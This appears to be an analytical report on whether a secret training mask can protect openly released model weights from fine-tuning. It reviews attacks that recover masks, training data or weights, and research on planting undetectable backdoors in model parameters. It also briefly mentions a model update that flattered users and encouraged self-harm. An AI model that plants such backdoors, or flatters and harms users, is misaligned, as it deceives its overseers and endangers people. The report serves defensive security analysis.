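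Haim and colleagues assume that the equation holds for every weight and solve for the data. To look for a mask, an outsider would instead start with data similar to the training set and check which weights satisfy the equation. In a PMP model, an equation of this kind could hold only for the trained weights, since the frozen ones still have their random starting values. Averaging gradients, as described earlier, is a test of this type. If the data were private, the outsider would have to solve for the data and the mask together, which is much harder. PMP's language models are also far from the conditions of the original result, because they are Transformers trained briefly with AdamW.

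### Training text and its proportions

The image method doesn't work directly on text because it relies on small changes to pixels, and words can't be changed by small amounts. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for existing texts that could replace the ones a developer used for fine-tuning.

Morris and colleagues assume an outsider who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, knows the optimiser and the number of steps, and can search a large public collection of text. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. The outsider calculates each candidate text's gradient and picks a set of texts that would together push the original model in that direction. To save computing power, Morris and colleagues used only the last layer's gradients and compressed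 them.

They tested the chosen texts by training a new model on them. For GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights, they chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages and labeled them with the fine-tuned model. The table shows the resulting accuracy on three classification tasks.

| Task | Random passages | Chosen passages | Real fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 66% | 80% | 88% |
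| Encyclopaedia topics (14 classes) | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Film reviews (2 classes) | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The method recovers useful information from the weights, but it closes most of the gap only for news topics. The comparison slightly favours the real data, since that set had 10,000 examples.

Morris and colleagues also tested two of Meta's Llama 3.2 language models, with one and three billion weights, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds the test text easier to predict. The larger model's perplexity was 3.31 with random texts, 2.30 with texts chosen by comparing weights, and 2.01 with the real data. The smaller model's fell from 4.15 with random texts to 2.61 with chosen ones, but picking the texts with the lowest perplexity gave 2.63, so it is hard to say how much comparing weights contributed.

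The chosen texts were also not the original ones. On the Llama models, they were almost as far from the real data (1.329 on a distance measure) as random texts were (1.331). An outsider can evidently find data that works similarly to the developer's data without finding the data the developer used.

A developer may also withhold the proportions in which they mixed different kinds of data. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated these proportions for fine-tuned versions of BERT-Base and GPT-2 Small, which each have a little over 100 million weights. For each of four text datasets, they fine-tuned both models on 40 different mixtures of the dataset's categories, such as news topics or review scores, using 5,000 examples each time.

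Huang and colleagues assume an outsider who has the original and fine-tuned weights and some labelled examples from each category. The outsider draws a straight line between the two sets of weights and picks 15 points along it to stand in for the missing checkpoints. At each point, the outsider measures how strongly the examples from each category would push the model towards its final weights. A small neural network, trained on 32 fine-tuned models with known mixtures, converts these measurements into proportions. Huang and colleagues tested it on the other eight models, then repeated the training and testing with different splits until every model had been tested.

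The estimated proportions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Always guessing equal proportions was off by 15.4. The best rival method, which judges each example by how much fine-tuning reduced its loss, was off by 6.3 and 14.1. The new method therefore cut the error by about a quarter in each case. (The paper's text claims 35% and 30%, but its table gives 27% and 26%.)

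This is a real improvement, but the estimates for GPT-2 are still rough. The outsider also has a lot of help in this test, because they know all the categories in advance and can draw examples from the same source. Estimating how much web text, code and mathematics went into a full pre-training run would be harder.

### Family trees and earlier weights

Finding out whether two models are related is often easier. If they started from unrelated random values and their neurons don't happen to line up, the correlation between their weights should be close to zero. In a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 independent weights, chance would typically move the correlation only 0.0005 from zero, so even a value of 0.01 would be strong evidence of a common ancestor.

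A developer could try to disguise a copied model by reordering its neurons and their connections. The model would behave exactly as before, but its weights would no longer line up with the original's. Researchers have looked for fingerprints that survive such changes. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) lists several methods that work directly on weights. HuRef builds its fingerprint from the attention weights, AWM matches layers before comparing them, and PDF correlates statistics of the weights in each layer. More recent methods use spectral properties, which reordering leaves unchanged.

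Other methods reconstruct whole family trees of models. *TokenPrint* (2026) cites one, Model Tree Heritage Recovery, which uses the weights to infer which models were fine-tuned from which. Geometry suggests why this is possible. If two people fine-tune the same model and each moves its weights a distance *d* in unrelated directions, both versions are *d* from the parent but about 1.4*d* from each other, so the parent is the model closest to both.

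*TokenPrint* notes that such methods mainly apply when one model inherited its weights from another. The only earlier weights a PMP model inherited are its initialisation, which is unpublished.

An outsider can sometimes reconstruct an unpublished parent model from versions fine-tuned from it. Averaging several versions helps because their unrelated changes partly cancel. If the changes have nothing in common, the average of 16 versions is about a quarter as far from the parent as each version is.

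Versions made with LoRA can allow a much better reconstruction of the parent. LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding a product of low rank, meaning one that affects only a few independent directions. The outsider looks for a parent matrix whose differences from all the versions have low rank. Two versions usually leave many possible answers, but in exact arithmetic three generally leave only one. The first version's changes can be isolated because they appear in its differences from both of the others. Rounding makes the reconstruction less exact.

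For a PMP model, this would only reproduce the released weights. It wouldn't recover the initialisation, because pre-training changes are not restricted to a few directions and there is normally only one model from each initialisation.

But fine-tuned versions of a PMP model could reveal the mask in another way. If a partner fine-tunes with the mask and publishes the result, anyone can subtract the original release from it, just as with a public starting model. If 20% of the trained weights round back to their old values, as in the earlier example, one such version would give 86% accuracy. With three versions, only 0.8% of the trained weights would appear unchanged in all of them if the rounding were independent, and accuracy would be over 99%. In practice, accuracy would be somewhat lower because large weights are the most likely to round back each time.

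The developer could make the same mistake by using the mask to turn a PMP model into an assistant and then publishing both versions. That would reveal the mask almost as fully as publishing it. Morris and colleagues note that Meta published both a base version and an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, and that DeepSeek published both R1 and the model it came from.

Reusing a seed would also be risky. If two PMP models of the same size started from identical weights but had unrelated masks with a ratio of 0.7, about 9% of their weights would be frozen in both and match exactly.

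### What carries over to a mask

The next table compares the main experiments to mask recovery. In the last row, the outsider has only what a PMP developer intends to publish.

| Work | What the outsider had | Size of model | What they tried to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Final weights and 1,758 similar networks with known settings | 92,868 weights | One choice from a short list for each setting |
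| Habani and colleagues | Final weights, architecture and type of optimiser | Small image classifiers | 500 training images |
| Morris and colleagues | Weights before and after fine-tuning, public text and some training details | Up to 3 billion weights | 1,000 substitute texts |
| Huang and colleagues | Weights before and after fine-tuning, labelled examples and 32 similar models | A little over 100 million weights | 3 to 10 proportions |
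| Mask recovery | Final weights | 1.1 billion weights | 1.1 billion mask entries |

Recovering a mask takes far more information than recovering a training setting, which favours a developer who withholds the mask. Identifying one of three optimisers takes about 1.6 bits. A mask with a ratio of 0.7 holds up to 0.88 bits per weight, or about 121 megabytes for TinyLlama even with perfect compression. Methods that recover a setting or a proportion combine weak evidence from many weights into one answer, whereas recovering a mask requires a separate answer for every weight.

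Training images are a partial exception. Five hundred images of digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, contain 392,000 brightness values, far more to recover than a few general facts. But each pixel influences many weights, which gives the outsider many clues to its value, whereas a frozen weight's value is evidence of little besides its own mask entry.

The same argument doesn't rule out recovering general facts about the mask. An outsider could train a few thousand small networks, some with masks and some without, and use Eilertsen and colleagues' method to learn to tell them apart. That might be enough to determine whether a developer used a mask at all.

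The text experiments also relied on a reference checkpoint. As long as nobody publishes a second version made with the mask, a PMP developer is better protected because no such checkpoint exists.

The need for many similar networks is a smaller obstacle for predicting masks than for predicting optimisers. Eilertsen and colleagues had to train a whole network to get one example of an optimiser's effect, whereas a single small PMP model gives its owner a labelled example for every weight, or millions in total. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues' method, which can produce a separate output for each neuron and which they use for pruning, might be adaptable to predicting mask entries. It would have to produce outputs for individual weights and work on larger models.

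Patterns that an outsider finds in their own models may not hold in someone else's. Schürholt and colleagues trained programs to rank networks by the gap between their performance on training data and on new data. For networks trained on the same dataset, the rank correlation between predicted and actual gaps was 0.35 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For networks with the same architecture but a different dataset, it was −0.04 to 0.39. An outsider would therefore do best to match the developer's architecture, training text and training recipe as closely as possible, which is fairly easy for the published PMP models.

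## Can a mask be hidden so that no practical test finds it?

A PMP model could withstand every test described so far and still be unsafe, because someone may later think of a better test. Cryptographers try to rule this out by proving that no program can find a secret in a reasonable time, as long as some well-studied problem is as hard as it seems. Such proofs exist for certain secrets in a model's weights, but not for training masks.

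### Missing information and information out of reach

An outsider cannot extract a secret that the release does not contain, even with unlimited computing power. A secret that the release does contain can still be protected in practice if extracting it would take far too long.

A PMP model that started from a random 256-bit seed contains its mask, because a program that tried every seed would eventually regenerate the initial weights. But there are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, and at a million per second the search would take more than 10⁶³ years. If the developer instead took the initial values from physical noise and then deleted them, there would be no seed to find. The weight values would hold only statistical traces of the mask, and for many weights the evidence might not exist.

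A secret is usually safe enough if finding it would take impractically long, and ordinary encryption relies on this. But showing that one search is slow proves little, because a faster method may exist. Cryptographers therefore look for a reduction, a method for turning any program that breaks a scheme into one that solves a well-known hard problem. The scheme is then secure as long as nobody can solve that problem.

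### Security games for released weights

*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to schemes that transform a model's weights before release, so that people can run the model without getting the original weights. The paper defines security through games, which are experiments with a fixed rule for when the adversary wins. A scheme is secure if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible advantage.

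In the weight-recovery game, the adversary receives the released version and must produce weights that match the originals within a small tolerance. Yang and colleagues consider this a weak standard, since many practical attacks don't need the full original weights. The efficient-inference game is for schemes designed to make the released version slow. The adversary must produce the model's output on a given input with less computation than the official method.

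The indistinguishability game is modelled on a standard test for encryption. The adversary sees two different sets of original weights, both trained on the same data, and a release made from one of them, and must say which one. Guessing is right half the time, so if *p* is the probability of a correct answer,

advantage = 2 × |p − ½|

An adversary who is right 75% of the time has an advantage of 0.5. Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme that is secure in this game also prevents weight recovery, because anyone who can recover the original weights can compare them with the two candidates.

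Yang and colleagues then tested TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme that slows the released model by up to eight times. It has no secret key. It replaces each weight in certain layers with several coefficients, each equal to the weight multiplied by a factor that depends on one unknown number. Dividing one of a weight's coefficients by another cancels the weight and leaves an equation with a single unknown, which a computer can solve. In six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, they recovered at least 99.7% of the transformed weights to within 1% of their true values. The largest model took under ten minutes on a machine without a GPU and cost about 22 cents.

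Yang and colleagues conclude that TaylorMLP fails all three games. Its failure is less clear in the efficient-inference game, which allows the adversary less computation than one slow run on one input. Recovering the weights took between 20 seconds and ten minutes, so the attack saves computation only when the adversary runs the model on many inputs, as people do with language models.

The TaylorMLP paper claimed that nobody could feasibly fine-tune the released model, but it offered no formal definition or proof. PMP's claim that its mask is hard to detect also lacks a formal definition and proof.

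### The same games for a mask

None of these games fits PMP without changes. A PMP developer publishes the trained weights as they are, so an adversary could recover them by copying the file. The games would have to be about the mask instead, and nobody appears to have published such a version.

In one indistinguishability game, the developer creates two masks by the same procedure, picks one by coin flip, trains with it and publishes the weights. The outsider sees both masks and has to say which one the developer used. If PMP's mask is useful, the outsider can win by fine-tuning the model once with each mask and picking the one that works better. If both masks worked equally well, partners would gain nothing from having the real one.

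A test that needs less computation can also identify which of two candidate masks was used, by comparing the variance of two groups of weights. Two unrelated masks with a ratio of 0.7 disagree on 42% of the weights. In TinyLlama, about 231 million weights are then trained under the first mask and frozen under the second, and another 231 million are the reverse. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and training typically shifts them by 0.002, the variance of the trained group is 1% higher. This difference is too small to classify a single weight, but between groups of this size it is about 76 standard errors.

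This standard is probably too strict for a mask. A password is hard to guess, but it would fail a similar test because anyone given two candidates can check which one opens the account. A recovery game makes more sense. The outsider receives the weights, a description of the method and similar training text, and must produce a mask that beats the baseline in each layer by an agreed margin. Another option, which follows Choi's approach, is to let the outsider win by matching a partner's fine-tuning results at less than, say, ten times the partner's cost, though the outsider might do this without finding the mask.

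Unlike a password, a mask may work even if it is only partly correct. If masks help in proportion to their accuracy, an outsider could start with a random mask, change part of it, fine-tune the model and keep the change if the result improves. Doing this for a billion separate weights would take far too long, but it might work for whole layers or rows.

Another proposal appears to avoid this problem. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights that behave differently when a user rearranges about 5% of the weights according to a secret key. The key specifies which attention heads and neurons to swap between layers. In one test, they locked 400 invented biographies behind such a key. The smaller model recalled all of them with the full key but almost none with a random 85% of it. Accuracy rose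 only once more than 90% of the swaps were correct. An outsider gradually improving a guess at the key would therefore get almost no feedback until the guess was nearly correct.

Part of the secret was detectable in the weights. After training on the private data, the rearranged parts differed in magnitude from the rest, and a simple threshold identified them with an F1 score of about 54%. (F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the right items with few false alarms. If 5% of the items were right, marking everything would score about 10%.) El Feghali and colleagues point out that an outsider would still need to know how to rearrange these parts, and that the number of possible arrangements is enormous. They don't claim a cryptographic proof, and they list several stronger attacks they did not try.

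This is a bad sign for PMP, because its mask specifies only which weights belong to the trained set, and that is the kind of information that leaked here. An outsider who learns it does not also have to find an arrangement.

### Secrets in random weights

The strongest positive result comes from work on tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a client who pays someone else to train some simple models cannot tell whether the trainer has hidden something in them, even with all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer runs the normal training program and changes only the random numbers that go into it.

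One of their arguments relies on a problem called sparse PCA. Imagine a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. In the honest version, every entry is an independent random number from a normal distribution with variance 1. In the altered version, each row also contains a random multiple of one secret pattern that involves only 20 of the columns. In the usual notation, the rows come from one of two distributions:

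honest: N(0, I)  altered: N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix, so the columns are independent and have variance 1. The secret pattern v is a list of 2,048 numbers, 20 of them nonzero, with Euclidean length 1. θ is the strength of the pattern.

Someone who knows v can easily tell the tables apart by taking the dot product of each row with v and calculating the variance of the results. If θ is 0.5, the variance is about 1.5 for the altered table and 1 for the unaltered one, a difference of 16 standard errors.

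Without v, the same pattern is very hard to see. Each of the 20 columns has a variance of only 1.025, which is less than one standard error above normal. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way to find the direction in which data vary most, doesn't help either, because a random table of this size has directions with a variance of nearly 4 by chance. There are more than 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 20 columns out of 2,048, so nobody could check them all.

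Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, state the assumption formally for a table with *t* rows and *d* columns and a pattern with *k* nonzero entries. They assume that no polynomial-time program does noticeably better than guessing if *k* is at most about √d and θ is small compared with k√(log d / t). Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

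The evidence for this assumption comes from the planted-clique problem. If a coin toss decides whether to join each pair of 10,000 points with a line, the largest group in which every pair is joined (a "clique") will have about 20 points. Joining 50 randomly chosen points to each other then plants a clique much larger than any that chance would produce. Checking every group of 50 would reveal it, but no fast method is known. Researchers conjecture that none exists when the planted clique has fewer than about √n of the n points, here 100. They have shown how to turn planted-clique problems into sparse-PCA problems, so a fast program for sparse PCA in the assumed range would disprove the conjecture.

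Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Telling weights that contain a secret sparse pattern from ordinary random weights is as hard as the planted-clique problem. They prove a similar result for random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through random cosine functions and trains only a simple classifier on top. That proof relies on a different assumption, Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which is tied to hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points).

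Choudhary and colleagues extended the sparse-PCA argument to trained image classifiers. Trained weights don't follow a known distribution, so there is no obvious honest version to compare an altered model with. They therefore made a reference model by adding random noise to some of the original classifier's weights. The altered model also has a faint sparse pattern under the noise. They prove that telling the two models apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Subtracting the original weights should not help, because it leaves either pure noise or noise with the pattern in it, which is the sparse-PCA problem again.

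In tests on three architectures and three image datasets, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing, and the altered models lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. The proof shows only that nobody can detect the pattern under the noise. Someone with the original weights could easily see that noise had been added.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, implemented the CLWE construction in ordinary Python code. No test of the models' weights or behaviour found a difference between altered models and unaltered ones at the 5% significance level. This also held across ten settings with up to 128 input dimensions.

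This shows that the construction can be built with common tools, but it is weak evidence that nobody could detect the construction. Collins and colleagues used general-purpose statistical tests and did not try to break CLWE. To check the tests' sensitivity, they compared two honest models and again found no difference, but that comparison can only reveal false alarms. A better check would be to plant a difference that a good test should find and see whether these tests find it. They acknowledge that they chose the model sizes for convenience and that their results don't show these sizes to be cryptographically secure.

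### Why PMP does not get this guarantee

The proofs for the sparse-PCA construction don't apply to PMP, although PMP's frozen weights are also untrained random numbers. That construction hides a faint pattern in random values, while PMP hides which weights were trained and which kept their random values. The trained weights no longer have a distribution that can be written down, so a proof has no definite distribution to compare.

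The secrets also differ greatly in size. Choosing 20 columns out of 2,048 takes about 160 bits, and the same choice applies to every row. A mask for a matrix of the same size holds up to 3.7 million bits because it has a separate entry for each weight. The hardness assumption covers only patterns that involve a small share of the columns, whereas PMP freezes 30% of the weights.

The PMP developer also picks the mask by a published rule. A secret is easiest to protect if every possible value is equally likely. PMP's rule makes some masks much more likely than others, for example in the embedding table.

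A more basic problem is that PMP works only if the trained and frozen weights behave differently. In the other constructions, the sparse pattern matters only in one secret direction, which an outsider has almost no chance of finding by accident. PMP is supposed to disrupt ordinary fine-tuning, so its effect has to appear in the directions an outsider would naturally try. The outsider can look for that effect by measuring gradients, curvature or the results of fine-tuning with different masks. Recovering the whole mask may still be hard, but a designer can't remove every functional difference between the trained and frozen weights without also removing the obstacle to fine-tuning.

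Wang and colleagues provide no reduction from a hard problem. A reduction would have to show that any program that recovers PMP masks could also be used to solve a hard problem such as finding planted cliques. This looks difficult because the outcome of training depends in complicated ways on the text, the optimiser and all the other weights. Adding noise, as Choudhary and colleagues did, would make the distributions easier to describe. But the noise would have to hide the difference between trained and frozen weights across the whole model, which could damage the model much more than hiding one faint pattern would.

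### What a designer could change

Several changes could make a mask harder to recover. Wang and colleagues tested only one, choosing the mask at random, and measured how this affected fine-tuning, not how well it hid the mask. The rest of this assessment is based on analysis rather than experiments.

The easiest improvement is to use the long, secret seed discussed earlier, which does not affect how well PMP hinders fine-tuning. The choice of random number generator also matters, because many common ones are fast but easy to predict. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs of the Mersenne Twister, Python's default generator, can calculate all later outputs. The released weights of a PMP model may contain runs of this length, since a frozen row of TinyLlama's embedding table holds 2,048 consecutive initial values. An outsider would first have to convert the weights back into the generator's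 outputs, and rounding would make this harder. Still, a developer should use a generator designed for cryptography, which prevents such prediction with almost no extra computation.

A developer could also add noise to the frozen weights just before release. Even someone with the initial values would then find no exact matches. If the noise were as large as the typical shift of the trained weights, it would also remove the difference in variance between the two groups. However, the trained weights were trained to work with particular frozen values. The earlier estimate from *SeedPrints* suggests a typical shift of about 0.03 after 10 billion tokens. Noise of that size would exceed the frozen weights' standard deviation of 0.02 and would probably ruin the model. After a very short run with shifts of about 0.002, noise of matching size might do little harm.

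A gentler method would be to draw the frozen weights from a wider distribution at the start, so that their variance matches that of the trained weights at the end of training. The trained weights could then adapt to the frozen values. But the developer would need to know the mask before setting the initial weights, and PMP uses the initial weights to find the mask, so this method suits a random mask better.

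The developer could also train all the weights for a short final phase. This removes exact matches and shrinks the average gradients of the frozen weights. In the earlier two-weight example, the frozen weight was 0.5, its best value was 1 and its gradient was −1. With a step size of 0.1, ten training steps bring the weight to 0.95 and the gradient to −0.11. An outsider who averages gradients would then need about 87 times as many batches to detect the gradient. But the weight has also moved 89% of the way to its best value. If PMP works because the frozen weights never adapted, most of the protection is lost. If it works because the loss curves steeply along those weights, the protection could survive, but the curvature would also remain and might reveal the mask.

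Choosing the mask at random, with the same ratio in every layer, makes the selection rule useless to an outsider and keeps it from freezing whole rows of the embedding table. The developer could generate the mask from a 256-bit key and send partners 32 bytes instead of a file of about 140 megabytes. One drawback, measured by Wang and colleagues, is that outsiders could fine-tune models with random masks more easily on most tasks. Random selection also doesn't remove the differences in values and gradients that training creates.

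| Change | What it hides | What can still reveal the mask | Likely effect on protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long secret seed and cryptographic generator | Exact matches with regenerated initial weights | Variances, gradients, the selection rule | None |
| Noise on frozen weights before release | Exact matches and, with enough noise, differences in variance | Gradients, though less clearly; the selection rule | Unknown; may damage the model |
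| Short final phase that trains everything | Exact matches and much of the gradient signal | Curvature, some differences in variance | Possibly large loss |
| Random mask | Patterns created by the selection rule | Variances, gradients, curvature | Some loss, as Wang and colleagues measured |

A developer could combine a secret seed, a random mask and a wider distribution for the frozen weights. If training shifts were independent and normally distributed, as in the simple model used earlier, individual weight values would then contain no information about the mask. Real shifts are unlikely to be so regular, and an outsider could still measure gradients. It is an open question whether these irregularities or gradients would reveal the mask with a practical amount of computation, but someone could test this on a small model.

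### Withholding some of the weights

Developers can avoid having to hide a mask by leaving some of the weights out of the released file. Outsiders can't read those weights from the file, although they may be able to train replacements. But nobody else can run the complete model without the developer's help, whereas a PMP model runs anywhere.

In an early example, *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022), Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues considered a company that wants to run its model on someone else's server without revealing the weights. The server can calculate with encrypted weights, but this is slow, so they tried encrypting only some of the weights. They report that revealing up to 80% of the weights of a small image classifier caused practically no loss of security, while the encrypted multiplications became four times faster. They measured security by how accurately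 an adversary could imitate the model.

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) describes Talaria, a system for cloud services that keeps all the weights on the provider's hardware. Steps that don't need weights run in a protected virtual machine, which is meant to keep the customer's text private. The protection does not change the output. Talaria is a way to sell access to a closed model, so customers never receive weights they could fine-tune.

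With *CryptoTensors* (2025), customers receive an encrypted model file, and a separate service supplies the key if they meet the developer's conditions. This protects a copied file from someone without the key. But an authorised customer's computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so without special hardware, a customer who controls the computer could probably copy them from memory.

The closest alternative to PMP is a partly protected release. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) leaves most weights open for fine-tuning but assumes that the provider can protect a small safety component, for instance by encrypting it or building it into later steps of the computation. During fine-tuning, this component is meant to block gradients from harmful examples and let others through. In six combinations of model and dataset, the models gave harmful answers about as often after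 harmful fine-tuning as before. The trade-off between blocking harmful examples and allowing safe ones was clearer with one of the datasets.

Unlike Wang and colleagues, they tested their defence against harmful data. But they considered only outsiders with a small budget, such as one GPU and about 100 harmful examples, and excluded any attempt to remove, bypass or retrain the protected component. Their results therefore depend on whether the provider can keep that component in place on a computer that someone else controls, and they did not test this.

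## Is withholding training information a sound safeguard for released models?

A secret mask might be worth using even if nobody can prove that it will stay secret, depending on how much damage a leak would do and how much the secrecy would hinder people who have good reasons to know the mask. The debate about such secrets began with military ciphers in the nineteenth century, and one of its oldest rules applies directly to PMP.

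### Secret keys and secret methods

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for designing military ciphers. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) paraphrases the best known as saying that a system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more briefly: "The enemy knows the system being used". Both used "system" to mean the method. The people who use a cipher still keep a key secret, such as a long random number. Another of Kerckhoffs's principles was that they should be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like.

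A bank can tell everyone which encryption algorithm it uses, because only the key has to stay secret. If the key leaks, the bank replaces it. If the bank's security depended on keeping the algorithm secret, a single former employee could defeat it by revealing the algorithm, and the bank would have to find a new one.

PMP nominally follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since Wang and colleagues published the selection rule and the default mask ratio and meant only the mask to be secret. But their argument that the mask is hard to detect also assumes that outsiders don't know the ratio or the typical gradient sizes. A reader of the paper can find out both, so neither counts as a secret under the principle. A fair test would give the outsider everything except the mask and the initial weights or seed that could reveal it.

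Many other things that developers withhold would make poor keys. A learning rate is easy to guess because developers choose from a narrow range of sensible values. Training text is harder to guess, but a developer can't replace it after a leak. Developers may still have good reasons to keep the text private, for instance if it contains personal information. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* points out that security engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data it handles, whereas a model's training data partly determines how the model behaves. Security specialists use "security by obscurity" as a criticism, and it applies to a safeguard that works only while outsiders don't know the training recipe.

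### The length of the key

The more values a key can take, the harder it is to guess. If all values are equally likely, the key's length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of how many there are. The ten-weight matrix has 120 possible masks with seven ones, which gives log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits. For a large model with mask ratio *r*, the number of bits per weight is very nearly

H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂ (1 − r)

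At a ratio of 0.7, this comes to 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits per weight. For TinyLlama, that gives the 121 megabytes mentioned earlier, or about 970 million bits, compared with 256 bits for a strong encryption key.

But 121 megabytes is an upper limit. PMP calculates its mask from the initial weights and the warm-up text by a fixed rule, so the mask contains no more secret information than those inputs do. If an outsider knows the code, the hardware and the text, and the only unknown is a 32-bit seed, there are at most 4.3 billion possible masks, and the effective key is 32 bits long, however large the file. If the seed is also known, the outsider could repeat the 500-step warm-up and obtain the mask, or something very close to it if the hardware rounds differently from run to run.

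Even a mask with the full 121 megabytes of secret information could be easier to find than a 256-bit key, because an outsider could recover it piece by piece. A padlock with four dials of ten digits each takes up to 10,000 attempts if it reacts only to the complete combination, but at most 40 if each dial clicks at the right digit. Tests on gradients or weight values are more like the padlock that clicks, since they provide evidence about each weight separately.

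If such tests label 95% of the weights correctly, the outsider is still missing up to H(0.05) = 0.29 bits per weight, or 39 megabytes in total, and no computer could search that many possibilities. Yet a mask that is 95% accurate might be good enough for fine-tuning, so the number of possible masks is a poor measure of how much protection PMP offers.

### One mask for every partner

In the scheme Wang and colleagues describe, the developer gives every authorised user the same mask. The mask records which weights pre-training changed, so each model has only one. With encryption, by contrast, a company can lock the same document under a different key for each customer.

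A shared secret becomes less safe as more people hold it. Suppose each partner has a 2% chance per year of leaking the mask, independently of the others. With ten partners, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. With 50 partners, it is 64%. Some leaks would be accidental, since anyone could subtract the original weights from a fine-tuned model that a partner publishes.

If every partner has an identical file, a leaked copy doesn't show who leaked it. The developer could make leaks traceable by marking a different set of 1,000 trained weights as frozen in each partner's copy. With 770 million trained weights, the change should make no noticeable difference to fine-tuning. However, two partners who compared their copies would discover the differences. Nobody appears to have tried marking copies this way with PMP.

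The developer might instead keep the mask secret and fine-tune the model for each partner. But a partner who receives the new weights can compare them with the public release and work out most of the mask. To prevent that, the developer would also have to run the fine-tuned model on its own computers, and the partner would be back to using a closed model.

A leak also can't be undone. A company can replace a leaked encryption key to protect future messages, but a PMP developer can't assign a new mask to a finished model, because the model was pre-trained with the old one. Training it further with a second mask wouldn't help, since subtracting the old release from the new one would show which weights the second phase changed. The developer would have to pre-train a new model, and people who had the old one could still fine-tune it with the leaked mask.

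*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show that a developer can't recall weights it has released. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which people could use only through its service. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. Taking a file off the main download site doesn't remove it from circulation. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

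The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends stopping downloads of a harmful model, which can slow its spread, and releasing a safer replacement, which can make it obsolete sooner. Both are partial remedies. They would be reasonable responses to a leaked mask, but neither would restore the protection that came from keeping the mask secret.

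### How much a delay is worth

Supporters of withholding can accept all this and still argue that a temporary obstacle is better than none. Even *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* concedes that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because attackers must first learn how it works. The paper objects to hiding as the main protection but accepts it as one measure among many.

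Casper and colleagues similarly write that, with enough data and fine-tuning, people can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make this laborious. By that standard, PMP could still be worthwhile even if someone eventually finds the mask, provided the extra work is substantial. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If PMP made a $50 attack ten times as expensive, the $500 price might deter someone who was merely curious but not an organised group.

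Attackers may also need to recover a mask only once. After one person publishes it, everyone else can use it without repeating the work. An obstacle that each attacker had to overcome separately would stay effective for longer.

A delay could still be valuable to a company worried about competition. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only six to twelve months. If a model is out of date after a year, keeping its mask secret for that long may protect most of the income from adapting it. The argument is weaker for misuse, because a model that gives dangerous instructions remains dangerous after better models appear. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare, for example by fixing software the model could help to attack.

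A secret mask also helps only if outsiders have no good alternative to the model. NTIA recommends judging the risk of a release by what it adds to the risk from models that are already public. The same reasoning applies to safeguards, because someone who finds a PMP model hard to adapt can download an ordinary model of similar ability and fine-tune that instead. A secret mask would therefore be most useful on a model much more capable than any other open model, but a failure there would also do the most harm.

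### Combining a mask with other measures

The UK AI Security Institute finds that no current method can guarantee the safety of an open-weight model, but that several together can reduce the risk. How much a second method adds depends on whether the same people can defeat both. Suppose each of two methods stops 80% of would-be misusers. If the failures are independent, 4% get past both, but if anyone skilled enough to defeat one can also defeat the other, 20% do.

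Filtering harmful material out of the training data is an obvious measure to combine with a mask. The institute ranks it as one of the two most important measures for open-weight models. In a study it conducted with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering was reportedly over ten times as effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training. Filtering also satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, since a developer could publish a description of the filter without putting the missing material back into the model.

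Filtering is still not a guarantee. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) asked whether one can prove that a model will be slow to relearn something by measuring how little information about it remains at release. They examined mutual information, a measure that is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help you predict another.

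A tiny model shows why this isn't enough. It multiplies its input *x*, which is either 1 or −1, by a single weight *a*, and the right answer is *x*. At release *a* is 0, so the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at release is −1, so a single training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1, and the model then gives the right answer every time. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee also needs limits on how fast training can change the model, though they stress that filtering and removing knowledge after training can still be useful.

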